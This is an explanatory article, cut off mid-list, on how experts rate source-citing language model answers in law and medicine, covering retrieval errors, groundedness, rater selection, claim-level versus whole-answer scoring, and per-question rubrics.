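# How experts rate language model answers that cite sources: correctness, relevance, groundedness and types of hallucination

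## What a grounded answer is and what a rater can judge about it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A grounded answer is one that a model is meant to base on identified documents. Usually a system has retrieved these documents for the question, and the answer cites them. Search engines, legal databases and medical assistants all produce such answers.

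The citations let a reader check the answer, and the check often fails. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported an analysis in which the sources did not support one claim in nine. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check by itself; some studies call it a "statement" or an "atomic fact". In law and medicine, researchers often have lawyers and clinicians do the checking. The faults these experts can find in an answer depend a good deal on how the system produced it.

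### From a question to a cited answer

Without documents, a model answers from what it retained in its parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, calls this the closed-book setting and uses the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* as an example. A model will probably get the year right because the case, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, is famous. For an obscure case, the training text may contain little or nothing, and the model can then produce a realistic but wrong year. In the open-book setting, the system first looks the case up in a legal database and passes the record to the model with the question. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

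Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, or chunks, and computes an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the system computes its embedding too and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline modeled on those used in industry. It also uses a second model to score the retrieved passages against the question and reorder them, and the language model then writes its answer from only the top ones.

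Schreieder, Schopf and Färber note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of 134 papers, that standard RAG has no built-in way to point to its sources. Developers therefore have to add one. They can have the model write citation markers along with the text, or they can run a second pass that finds a source for each claim in the finished draft. Markers that the model writes are themselves generated text and may point to nothing. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) gives this as the reason for adding links afterwards, when they lead to documents that exist.

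Adding citations after an answer is written seems to help only a little. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), two annotators from a university library found citations that were invented, or that pointed outside the reference collection, in 41% of answers whose citations were generated with the text and 37% of those whose citations were added later. Nearly all the methods ran on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

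A model that receives documents still has its memory, and knowing many facts doesn't mean it will stick to the documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities separately, with automated scoring. On factual questions that models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.7%. On long answers that had to stay within a supplied document, o3 scored 36.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%. Both models are old by now, and the two sets of questions differ, so only the ranking within each set means much.

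### Where errors enter

An answer can go wrong because the question contains an error. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an account of tests in February 2026 on models with web search, describes a question with a mistaken name in it. Magesh and colleagues included a similar error on purpose when they asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided and that hardly anyone has cited since.

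Splitting documents into passages can also make answers worse. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, but the name "Philippines" appeared only in an earlier passage. The retriever therefore missed the passage with the answer and gave the model a less specific one, which led to a vaguer answer.

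Retrieval also fails when the passages are intact. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts review the top 16 passages that a conventional system retrieved for each of 200 medical questions. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 was relevant. Sometimes a system retrieves the right passage but then loses it when reordering the results. Leung and colleagues asked which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The passage giving one defendant's sentence ranked too low to reach the model, which replied that the context did not mention that sentence.

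Errors also arise when the model writes the answer. Asked to summarise a patient's medical history from hospital records, the model in Leung and colleagues' pipeline described Parkinson's disease, with symptoms, although the records described a man who had been generally healthy. Citation errors arise at this stage too. Kim and colleagues compared every reference in the answers with the retrieved passages and found no match for 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's. They checked a sample of these unmatched references by hand and could not trace 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's to any existing document.

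In one study, about three quarters of the wrong answers had gone wrong before the model began writing, although invented content gets most of the public attention. Leung and colleagues labelled 377 wrong answers by hand according to the earliest step that had failed: retrieval in 161, writing in 93, splitting the sources into passages in 77, and reordering the passages in 46. These answers came from a single pipeline, which its builders had deliberately left untuned, and the proportions would differ in another.

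A rater who sees only the finished answer cannot tell whether the retriever or the writer caused an error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring the two separately as well as together. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a set of test questions on Canadian case law, the model answers once from passages that the retriever found and once from passages taken only from the correct documents. If the answers are much better the second time, the retriever was at fault.

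### Three relations: to the question, to the world, to the source

A rater can compare an answer with the question, the world and the sources. An answer is relevant if it addresses what the user asked. It is correct if it agrees with the facts, the law in force or current medical knowledge. It is grounded if the sources support its claims.

An answer can easily have one of these qualities and lack another. Suppose a user asks what test American courts apply, under the federal Constitution, to a state law that restricts abortion. From 1992, courts applied the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which struck down laws that put an "undue burden" on the woman's choice. In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Courts now apply rational-basis review and uphold a law if the legislature could reasonably have thought that it served a legitimate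 interest. Here are four invented answers.

| Invented answer | Source it cites | Addresses the question? | Correct today? | Supported by the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court applies rational-basis review. | *Dobbs* (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The court applies rational-basis review. | *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The court asks whether the law places an undue burden on the woman's choice. | *Casey* (1992) | Yes | No | Yes |
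| The law at issue in *Dobbs* banned most abortions after fifteen weeks of pregnancy. | *Dobbs* (2022) | No | Yes | Yes |

*Miranda* is about the warnings police give before questioning a suspect, so an answer that cites it for an unrelated rule has the wrong citation even if it states the rule correctly. The wrong citation doesn't matter to a user who wants only the rule, but it is a problem for a lawyer who copies it into a brief. A single accuracy score would miss correct answers whose citations don't support them, a gap that *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats as distinct from factual error.

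The answer from *Casey* is harder to classify. It reports its source faithfully, and computer scientists would ordinarily call it grounded, because they ask only whether the text follows the documents supplied. Magesh and colleagues would not, because they also wanted the source to govern the question. They thought a lawyer has no use for a faithful report of law that no longer applies. Studies that report "groundedness" may therefore be measuring different things.

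The answer about the fifteen-week ban is true and supported, but useless. Real systems also produce such answers. When Leung and colleagues asked for the facts of a defendant's crimes, they got her conviction and life sentence, not the fact that she had tampered with the brakes of her business partner's car. Such a reply fails the FACTS Grounding test (Google DeepMind, 2024) however accurate it is, because the test checks whether a reply properly addresses the request before checking it against the document. Relevance is closely tied to completeness, which is whether the answer contains the information that an adequate answer needs.

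Each comparison requires different materials. To judge relevance, a rater needs the question and the answer. To judge groundedness, a rater needs the answer and the source, and using anything else can be a mistake. The annotators in *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for building and assessing RAG systems, were told to judge support only from the supplied passages and to ignore general truth. They were not to search the web or use their own knowledge of the subject. To judge correctness, a rater has to look beyond the answer and its sources or rely on a reference answer prepared by experts.

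The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of tests of search systems, backed by NIST, the US standards institute. In the 2025 round, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), assessors separately graded the relevance of retrieved passages, the coverage of essential points in the answers, and the support that each sentence had from the document it cited. A sentence with no citation automatically counted as unsupported. The paper's sample answer, on sport and society, has thirteen sentences, four of them without citations. One of the four correctly says that Title IX, the American law against sex discrimination in education, has increased women's participation in sport, but it would still score as "no support" because it has no citation.

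A rater who has only the answer and the documents cannot tell whether the model actually used the sources it cites. The model may have produced a claim from memory and then attached a source that supports it. In an experiment on a model, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of citations lacked genuine reliance on the source (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*). This may not matter much to a reader who wants to verify a claim, since the source supports it, but it matters more to someone who takes the citations as an account of how the model reached its answer.

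### Why experts do the rating, and how often

NIST trains its assessors in the task before they rate answers to general questions. Rating legal answers often also requires knowledge of the law beyond what the cited source says. One of the Lexis+ AI answers that Magesh and colleagues examined applied the undue-burden test and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned. *Reynolds* describes the test as the rule of *Casey*, and a rater has to know that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* to see that the description no longer holds. A careful lay reader who clicked on the link would probably have passed the answer. To catch such an error, a rater must read the case, weigh its authority and compare it with the claim it is cited for.

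Interpreting medical sources takes clinical knowledge. The results of a trial in healthy 40-year-olds may not apply well to a frail patient of 80, and a treatment that "halves" a risk may have lowered it from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. Rating completeness also takes clinical judgement, because somebody has to decide what a patient must be told. Kim and colleagues derived 1,924 must-have statements from expert answers to their 200 questions. Each statement is a single fact that an adequate answer to a given question has to contain. The expertise has to fit the task. Leung and colleagues did their own labelling of which step of a pipeline had failed, because it required people who understood RAG systems.

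The best count of how often researchers make these judgements comes from health care. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review, covers 157 studies of health-care systems that retrieve documents before answering, all from January 2024 to mid-May 2026. Human raters, often clinicians or other specialists, evaluated the systems in 94 of the studies (60%), but few of those studies report how well the raters agreed. Only 41 studies (26%) assessed grounding or faithfulness by any method, human or automatic. In at least 53 studies (94 minus 41), therefore, people rated the system's output but nobody tested whether the retrieved documents supported it.

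Even fewer studies made finer checks. Twenty-two checked support for individual claims, sentences or citations, and 12 checked whether the cited sources existed and supported the text attached to them. Forty-seven studies separately evaluated retrieval, the step at which Leung and colleagues found the most failures. The reviewers counted what each study reported but did not grade its quality, so the 41 may include cursory checks as well as rigorous ones.

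## Choosing the questions, the raters and the unit to be rated

Before experts rate answers that cite sources, researchers must choose the questions, the raters and how much text each rating covers. Any of these choices can change which system ranks highest.

### Which questions to ask

Ordinary requests show how a system performs in daily use, as long as they resemble what people really ask. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) took its questions from conversations between patients and doctors on K Health, an online medical service. Software filtered out statements and questions about billing or delivery, and a medical professional then read each of the roughly 26,000 questions that remained. The team kept only 1,212 because it wanted questions that a doctor could answer without knowing the patient. It kept a question about how genital herpes differs from HPV, for example, but dropped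 one from a patient who asked whether an allergic reaction could be related to "my age". The questions are real, but they reveal little about how well a model answers when the right answer depends on the patient's history.

Ordinary questions may rarely expose a system's weaknesses, so researchers add questions designed to do so. Magesh and colleagues included questions about recently changed law, to test whether a system finds the current rule, and questions that rest on a false premise, to test whether it corrects the user's mistake.

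A planted error can also test the raters. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, put medical questions to three chatbots and worded some of them to introduce a factual error. They expected an error in 35 sections of the replies because of this wording, but neither the first raters nor a model judge (a language model that rates answers in place of a person) had marked one. They sent these sections to a second set of reviewers, since a chatbot may have corrected the user.

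Some test sets also contain questions whose answers are not in the documents. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared two systems on 100 questions about 245 Korean regional policy reports. The reports contained answers to 90 of the questions. For each of the other ten, the team recorded the searches that had failed to find an answer. One system, MARO, uses five language-model agents to plan the search, retrieve passages, choose between drafts, write a cited answer and check it. The other, plain RAG, retrieves eight passages and writes its answer in a single step.

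Plain RAG declined all ten unanswerable questions, but it also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. MARO usually reported that the information was missing and then provided related information. For example, when asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for on-demand buses, it gave figures for general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020.

The share of unanswerable questions therefore matters a good deal. When a model judge graded correctness from 0 to 2, MARO led by 0.141 points on the answerable questions but by only 0.060 on all 100, because it trailed by about 0.67 on the ten unanswerable questions. At those rates, its lead would disappear if about 17% of the questions had no answer. Khoeurn and colleagues say they chose the mix to make a test and did not estimate what policy researchers ask.

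Researchers can also bias a question set by choosing questions after seeing which ones a system gets wrong. Magesh and colleagues ruled this out by registering their questions publicly before running them. Khoeurn and colleagues took a weaker precaution. They last changed MARO's prompts and rules on 14 September 2026, drafted the questions two weeks later and froze them before the first run. This kept them from tuning the system to the test. But they had not registered correctness as their main measure, so readers have to trust that they would have chosen it whatever the results.

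### Who counts as an expert, and what the rater sees

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians for *CQA-Eval* through the freelance marketplace Upwork. All had between 3 and 15 years of experience treating patients, but their specialties included pathology and radiology, while the questions were about primary care. So besides checking credentials, the team ran two pilot rounds in which candidates had to explain any large disagreement with other raters. Kim and colleagues assigned tasks by level of training. Medical students compared passages with must-have statements, and only residents and fellows judged factuality.

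Qualified people still miss most errors when they read a long answer once. The first raters in Cecil and Freedman's study were medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers. Wherever these raters disagreed with one another or with a model judge, a separate group of medical experts decided whether the section contained an error. A single first rater caught 21% of the sections labelled faulty once the experts' decisions were included, and the professionals, students and researchers all did poorly. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the experts saw the earlier comments and a persuasive but wrong one could have swayed them.

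Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an older set of chatbot answers with errors marked by its own annotators. They selected sections where the annotators had found no error but the model judge had flagged one, and medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of them. Some were minor errors that the original annotators were probably not looking for, such as a claim about stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could have harmed a patient, including one about how much bleeding is normal after that procedure.

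Raters also need time and access to reference works. In 12% of their judgements, Cecil and Freedman's medical experts said that they would have to do more research before deciding. If raters have a few minutes per answer and no reference works, their ratings will partly depend on what they remember.

Most careful studies hide which system wrote an answer, so that a rater's opinion of a product can't affect the score. Khoeurn and colleagues showed the two answers to each question under random labels, without system names or the number of sources. A reviewer could still have guessed which system was which by noticing that, on the unanswerable questions, plain RAG always refused and MARO never refused outright. Kim and colleagues put the answers in random order and removed the reference lists before asking about factuality. Removing the lists works only when raters don't have to judge the citations.

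Information about how a system works can change the score a rater gives to the same answer. Khoeurn and colleagues had a language model grade the same 100 MARO answers with and without the record of MARO's own checking step. Five of the correctness scores were higher with the record, and the rest were unchanged. The rater in this test was a model, but people may well be influenced too.

### Reference answers and must-have statements

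If experts prepare a reference answer, raters don't each have to research the question from scratch. The reference answer also sets out what an adequate answer must contain, which helps raters spot omissions that are hard to notice from the system's answer alone.

Manes and colleagues had six physicians answer 201 of the study's questions in plain language for patients, and another physician reviewed the answers. The writers had unlimited time and could consult medical references but not language models. The work took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000.

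GPT-4 then proposed how to split each answer into single statements, and a different panel of six doctors corrected, removed or added statements in about 7% of cases. After some 30 hours of work, they had 1,589 statements, or about eight per answer.

In the last step, the same panel of doctors separated the must-have statements from the nice-to-have ones, which are useful but not essential. For example, the answer to a patient's question about the itchiness of ringworm yielded four statements. The doctors labeled three of them must-have and the fourth nice-to-have, because it had nothing to do with itching. In total, they labeled 892 statements must-have and 697 nice-to-have.

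Splitting an answer into separate facts can distort it if the facts depend on one another. For high blood pressure in a patient with diabetes, one physician recommended either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, alone or with other medicines. A separate must-have for each drug would have rewarded an answer that recommended both, which the physician wanted to rule out. The panel therefore wrote one must-have, that treatment includes either drug but not both. Two nice-to-haves covered the medicines that could be combined with each drug.

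Manes and colleagues then defined two scores:

- Comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the answer conveys ÷ all must-have statements for the question
- Hallucination count = number of reference statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

In one example, the physicians wrote that combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with the antidepressant Zoloft may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction. The model's answer was that the two drugs had no known major interactions. This answer included none of the must-have statements and contradicted one statement, so it scored 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for hallucination.

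The second score does not count facts that a model invents about matters the reference answer never mentions. An empty answer also gets a perfect score of zero, so the score is meaningful only alongside comprehensiveness.

Choosing the must-haves requires judgement. The K-QA doctors agreed on theirs through discussion, so nobody knows how closely their lists would have matched if they had worked separately. Kim and colleagues reused these lists for 100 patient questions, and for 100 exam-style questions they had GPT-4o pick the must-haves from published explanations. A medical student who sorted 293 of the exam statements agreed with GPT-4o on 81%. K-QA averages 4.4 must-haves per question and Kim's combined set averages 9.6, so the exam-style half must average about 15. Exam explanations are probably longer than answers to patients, which would explain some of the difference. But GPT-4o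 may also be more likely than a doctor to call a fact essential, and a longer list makes it harder to write a complete answer.

References can also be too narrow. Khoeurn and colleagues had a language model draft the questions, reference answers and supporting passages, and a professor of management information systems checked them all. They later traced 195 claims in 20 of MARO's answers back to their sources. The chosen passages supported 24% of the claims, and other passages that MARO had retrieved supported another 55%. A rater who treated the chosen passages as the only evidence would have marked down many supported claims. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sensible alternative in which annotators start from the reference answer but look for outside evidence when that answer isn't enough to reach a judgement.

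### Whole answer, claim or span

Suppose a system replies: "Ringworm is a fungal infection. It often itches. An antifungal cream usually clears it within a few weeks. It cannot spread from person to person." The last sentence is false. A rater who judges the whole answer might record an error or, on a looser scale, call the answer mostly accurate. A rater who judges each claim would record three correct and one wrong. A rater who judges spans, or stretches of text, would mark the words "cannot spread".

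Rating whole answers is quick, but the ratings depend heavily on the labeling rule. Under the rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, one false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. A vague or incomplete answer counts as one only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim, so a system could improve its score by giving vaguer or less complete answers.

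Without such a strict rule, a reply that contains errors can still receive a high overall rating. Cecil and Freedman asked their first raters to rate each whole reply and then go through it section by section. Most replies of three or more sections that received the top overall rating had an error in at least one section. When every section of a one- or two-section reply had an error, the most common overall rating was still "fully accurate". Some of these errors were found only in the later review, so the raters were not necessarily contradicting themselves.

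Rating smaller units can raise agreement between raters on some qualities and lower it on others. Bologna and colleagues collected 300 answers to K-QA questions, a third written by physicians and the rest by two language models. Three physicians judged each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Rating sentences instead of whole answers raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3.

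Their explanation is that a rater can check a fact in isolation, while the relevance of a sentence depends on the rest of the answer. This seems right, since a sentence that defines a disease may look irrelevant until the next one uses the definition. *LongEval* (2023) had already reported that raters agreed more when they judged smaller units of long summaries, but only for faithfulness to the source, which they can also check largely in isolation.

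Sentence ratings also have to be combined into a verdict on the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, but as relevant if at least one sentence was relevant.

The physicians took an average of 460 seconds per answer to rate up to six sentences individually, and 239 seconds to rate the answer as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings from three sentences correlated strongly with ratings from six, and they recommend sampling to save time. Sampling is fine for estimating average quality but risky for finding out whether an answer contains any error. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it five times out of eight.

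Spans are the most precise unit, and they show a developer exactly which words to fix. But raters have to agree on both whether an error exists and where it begins and ends. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic answers, four experts each marked errors in their own field, and reviewers then checked the marks. The text marked by both expert and reviewer was 83% of the text marked by either. This is high, but it compares an expert with a checker, and four experts marking the same answers might have differed more. Span data are also scarce, and *SHAM-Bench* (2026) counts only two earlier benchmarks in which people marked spans across more than one kind of task.

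### Why longer answers contain more errors

The share of answers with at least one error rises with answer length, even if the individual claims are no less reliable. If each claim has probability p of being wrong and errors are independent, all n claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that a claim is wrong | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
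|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

When whole answers are rated, a system that gets 1% of its claims wrong but writes 50 claims per answer will look worse than one that gets 2% wrong and writes 20. Magesh and colleagues raised this point about the legal tool that wrote the longest answers in their test. The whole-answer error rate is still useful because it is the chance that a reader meets an error somewhere in an answer, but a fair comparison of systems also needs the error rate per claim.

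Real errors are not quite independent. A model that misreads a table may get several figures wrong in one answer and none in the next, and this clustering leaves more answers free of errors than the formula predicts. The 195 claims that Khoeurn and colleagues traced allow a rough check. About 18% of them contradicted a source or had no support in the retrieved passages. At just under ten claims per answer, the formula predicts that about 17 of the 20 answers would contain at least one such claim, but only 14 did. When GPT-5 reclassified the same claims, the formula predicted 18 such answers and there were 16. Both differences suggest clustering, but 20 answers of varying length are too few to confirm it.

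Missed errors distort the rate in the same direction. If 2% of claims are wrong and raters notice only one error in five, they will find an error in about 8% of 20-claim answers, even though about 33% contain one.

### When a rater cannot judge

Sometimes a rater can't tell whether an answer is right, and researchers need a rule for such cases. Kim and colleagues counted a statement as non-factual if the rater judged it unverifiable. Khoeurn and colleagues let reviewers choose "cannot assess", which removed that score from the average. An answer full of claims that nobody could check would score badly under the first rule but might not lose any points under the second.

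This option nearly decided the main result in Khoeurn and colleagues' study. Six reviewers compared answers from MARO and plain RAG on 240 cards. Each card showed the question, the reference answer, the supporting passages and one answer from each system. Five reviewers rated 28 cards each, covering one policy field and a shared block of ten questions. The sixth rated all 100 questions. Reviewers scored correctness from 0 to 2, and the team averaged the difference between the systems first across reviewers and then across questions.

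The sixth reviewer chose "cannot assess" for correctness on eight of the ten unanswerable questions. A clean refusal could earn full marks under the scoring guide, but the confusion is understandable because there was no correct figure to compare the answers with. The team clarified the instructions and had the reviewer rate all ten cards again.

| Treatment of the sixth reviewer's unanswerable cards | MARO's lead in correctness | 95% interval |
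|---|---|---|
| First ratings, with the eight "cannot assess" cards left out | +0.142 | 0.004 to 0.283 |
| Second ratings, with all ten cards included | +0.117 | −0.023 to 0.258 |

Researchers usually call a difference reliable when its interval excludes zero. By that standard, MARO was reliably more correct than plain RAG before the second rating but not after it. Yet the estimated difference had changed by only 0.025 on a two-point scale. It moved in plain RAG's favour, as expected when the average again includes questions that plain RAG properly refused to answer.

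The second ratings also had problems. A software fault overwrote some new scores, which the reviewer had to enter again. Three of the final scores gave MARO credit for answers that the same reviewer said had not refused correctly, and setting those to zero lowers the lead to 0.092. The choice of reviewers matters more. Without the sixth reviewer the lead is 0.040, and without one who strongly preferred plain RAG it is 0.167, with an interval that again excludes zero. Khoeurn and colleagues rightly conclude that they found no reliable difference in correctness, since the lead changes so much with these choices. A rule for unanswerable questions, tested on a few cards and registered in advance, would at least have assured readers that the result did not influence the choice of rule.

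MARO's lead in completeness was much larger, at 0.367 points (interval 0.250 to 0.491). The handling of the eight cards could not have affected this lead, because reviewers scored completeness only on questions that the reports could answer.

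## Judging correctness and relevance

A rater identifies the claims in an answer, determines what is true at the relevant date and place, compares the two, and decides whether the answer addresses the question. Magesh and colleagues illustrated their instructions to raters with the question of whether police officers in California must tell drivers why they have stopped them. A system might reply, "Yes. Since 2024, California officers have had to state the reason for a traffic stop."

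This reply claims that officers have the duty and that it dates from 2024. The rater checks these claims against California law as it stood when the system answered, because the state had no such statute in 2023 and other states make their own rules. Both claims match the statute, and together they answer the question.

The hardest part of judging correctness is often establishing what is true. Magesh and colleagues used a published answer key for bar exam questions and court websites for questions about the local rules of federal courts. For questions on which appeals courts disagreed, they used Bloomberg Law articles and checked whether later decisions had overruled the cases an answer cited. They relied on their own knowledge of the law for definitions of well-known doctrines.

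### Correct, incorrect or refused

Magesh and colleagues' raters chose among five labels, which the team merged into three categories for its results.

| Rater's label | When it applies | Category in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Everything is true and the answer fully responds to the question | Correct |
| Partially correct | Nothing is false, but the answer misses the substance of the question or leaves out relevant information | Correct |
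| Irrelevant or unhelpful | Nothing is false, but the answer does not address the question | Refusal |
| Stock refusal | The system gives a routine refusal | Refusal |
| Incorrect | The answer contains any false statement, even one that doesn't matter to the question | Incorrect |

A single false statement therefore makes the whole answer incorrect. Ask Practical Law AI, a research tool from the publisher Thomson Reuters, produced an answer about dying declarations, which are statements by a dying person that a court may admit as evidence. The answer cited the right federal rule and described its frequent use in homicide prosecutions, but it also included the claim that the rule could in theory apply to any case. The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so the answer counted as incorrect.

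To apply this standard, a rater has to check every detail, and details are easy to miss. The instructions include a sample of a correct answer that is incorrect by the team's own rule, because it attributes the California traffic-stop law to AB 1542 instead of AB 2773.

Questions with a false premise need a special rule, because the best reply may be that there is nothing to find. One question asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The raters counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct and "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal. The distinction makes sense because only the first reply gives the result of a search. But raters can't see whether the tool searched properly, and a tool that always gave the first reply would be rated correct on every false-premise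 question.

The three categories penalize false statements much more than omissions, so a system can do well by saying little. They suit a study of hallucination, which aims to count false statements, but are less suitable for deciding which tool a lawyer should use.

### One partial answer under several rules

The reply about California leaves out two parts of the law. Officers must give the reason for the stop before they start questioning the driver about a crime or traffic violation, and they may withhold it if they reasonably believe that doing so is necessary to protect life or property from an imminent threat. Suppose experts chose three must-have statements for this question, covering the duty to give the reason, the timing and the exception.

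The table shows the reply's scores under several rules. Its 1–5 scales come from a German study of answers about oral cancer, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026). The points in the last row are invented.

| Scoring rule | Score for the reply |
|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues' three categories | Correct |
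| Separate yes/no labels | Correct: yes. Relevant: yes. Complete: no |
| Share of must-have statements | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Vollmer and colleagues' 1–5 scales | Accuracy 3, comprehensiveness 2 |
| Rubric with 6 points for the duty, 2 for the timing and 4 for the exception | 6 of 12 points, or 50% |

The reply contains no errors, but it gets anything from a third of the marks to a full pass, depending on the scoring rule. If a results table reports only "accuracy", readers can't tell which of these rules was used.

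Separate scores also show which quality is lacking. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which three clinicians rated ChatGPT-3.5's replies to 60 Reddit posts about caring for someone with dementia. The replies scored 93% for factual accuracy but only 63% for comprehensiveness, and the clinicians found none harmful. In another study in the review, 12 experts rated ChatGPT-4o's advice to caregivers on 32 scenarios. Better-designed prompts made the advice more relevant but no more accurate.

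### Rating axes and five-point scales

Scoring several qualities separately became common in medicine with Med-PaLM, a medical language model from Google described in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). Clinicians judged whether each answer agreed with the scientific consensus, how severe and likely any harm would be, and whether the answer showed correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. They also looked for inappropriate content, missing content and bias. People without medical training judged whether the answer was helpful and addressed what the user wanted to know.

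These axes were the same for every question, so a clinician checking for missing content had to decide what each answer should have included. Later studies have tried to define this more precisely with reference answers, more detailed scales and, increasingly, separate criteria for each question.

Vollmer and colleagues combined rating scales with reference answers. They wrote 50 questions on Germany's guideline for oral cancer and took the reference answers from the guideline. They asked six systems each question three times, and three reviewers with expertise in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored all 900 answers from 1 to 5. For accuracy, 5 meant full agreement with the guideline, 3 meant "partially correct, missing key information", and 1 meant completely incorrect or contradicting the guideline. For comprehensiveness, each point stood for a fifth of the relevant content. The reviewers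 also scored clarity and marked whether each answer contained any hallucination, including claims that contradicted the reference answer.

| System | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Clarity | Answers marked as containing a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT, with the guideline | 3.80 | 4.13 | 4.89 | 7.3% |
| ConsensusGPT, with scientific literature | 3.50 | 4.22 | 4.92 | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.86 | 3.72 | 4.80 | 4.0% |
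| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.63 | 3.68 | 4.82 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.62 | 3.64 | 4.76 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.54 | 3.56 | 4.76 | 10.0% |

The systems' clarity scores hardly differed, since all of them write well. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because a score in the middle of the scale can reflect errors, omissions or both. Mistral averaged 2.63, between "mostly incorrect" and "partially correct", yet the reviewers marked a hallucination in only 1.3% of its answers. They may have taken points off mainly for missing information, or they may have used the hallucination mark sparingly, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

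The reviewers also used the scale differently over time, even though they agreed closely with one another within each round. In a second round, the team compared five models with and without the guideline and had the same experts score Custom GPT again. Custom GPT's accuracy score rose from 3.80 to 4.78.

Vollmer and colleagues connect the rise with a failure of blinding. They had removed citations from the answers before the second round, but when they asked the reviewers to guess which answers came from a system with the guideline, 98.5% of the guesses were right. Higher expectations of those answers probably don't fully explain the rise, because the reviewers seem to have become more generous to all the systems. The average over all 650 answers in the second round was 4.41. Even if every other answer had earned a 5, the four open-weight models without the guideline must have averaged about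 3.1, up from 2.7 in the first round.

Comparisons within a round are safer. In the second round, access to the guideline raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.61 points on average. A model judge that did not know which answers had used the guideline gave a similar figure, 0.64, and found hallucinations in 4% of answers with the guideline and 42% of answers without it. Because the judge could have shared the experts' bias, Vollmer and colleagues relied most on measures computed from the retrieval logs. These show that the system usually found the right passages and that many answers could be traced to them, but the study still depends on raters to judge whether the answers were correct.

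### Rubrics written for each question

A rubric replaces the general scale with a list of criteria for one question, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. The K-QA must-have statements are a simple rubric in which every item counts equally. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is more elaborate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create its 5,000 medical conversations in 26 specialties. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

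Each HealthBench criterion carries points, positive for something a good answer does and negative for something it should avoid. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the most it could have earned. Take an invented rubric for a parent whose two-month-old has a fever:

- +10 if the answer tells the parent to get medical care at once
- +4 if it explains how to take the baby's temperature
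- +3 if it lists signs of dehydration
- −8 if it recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children

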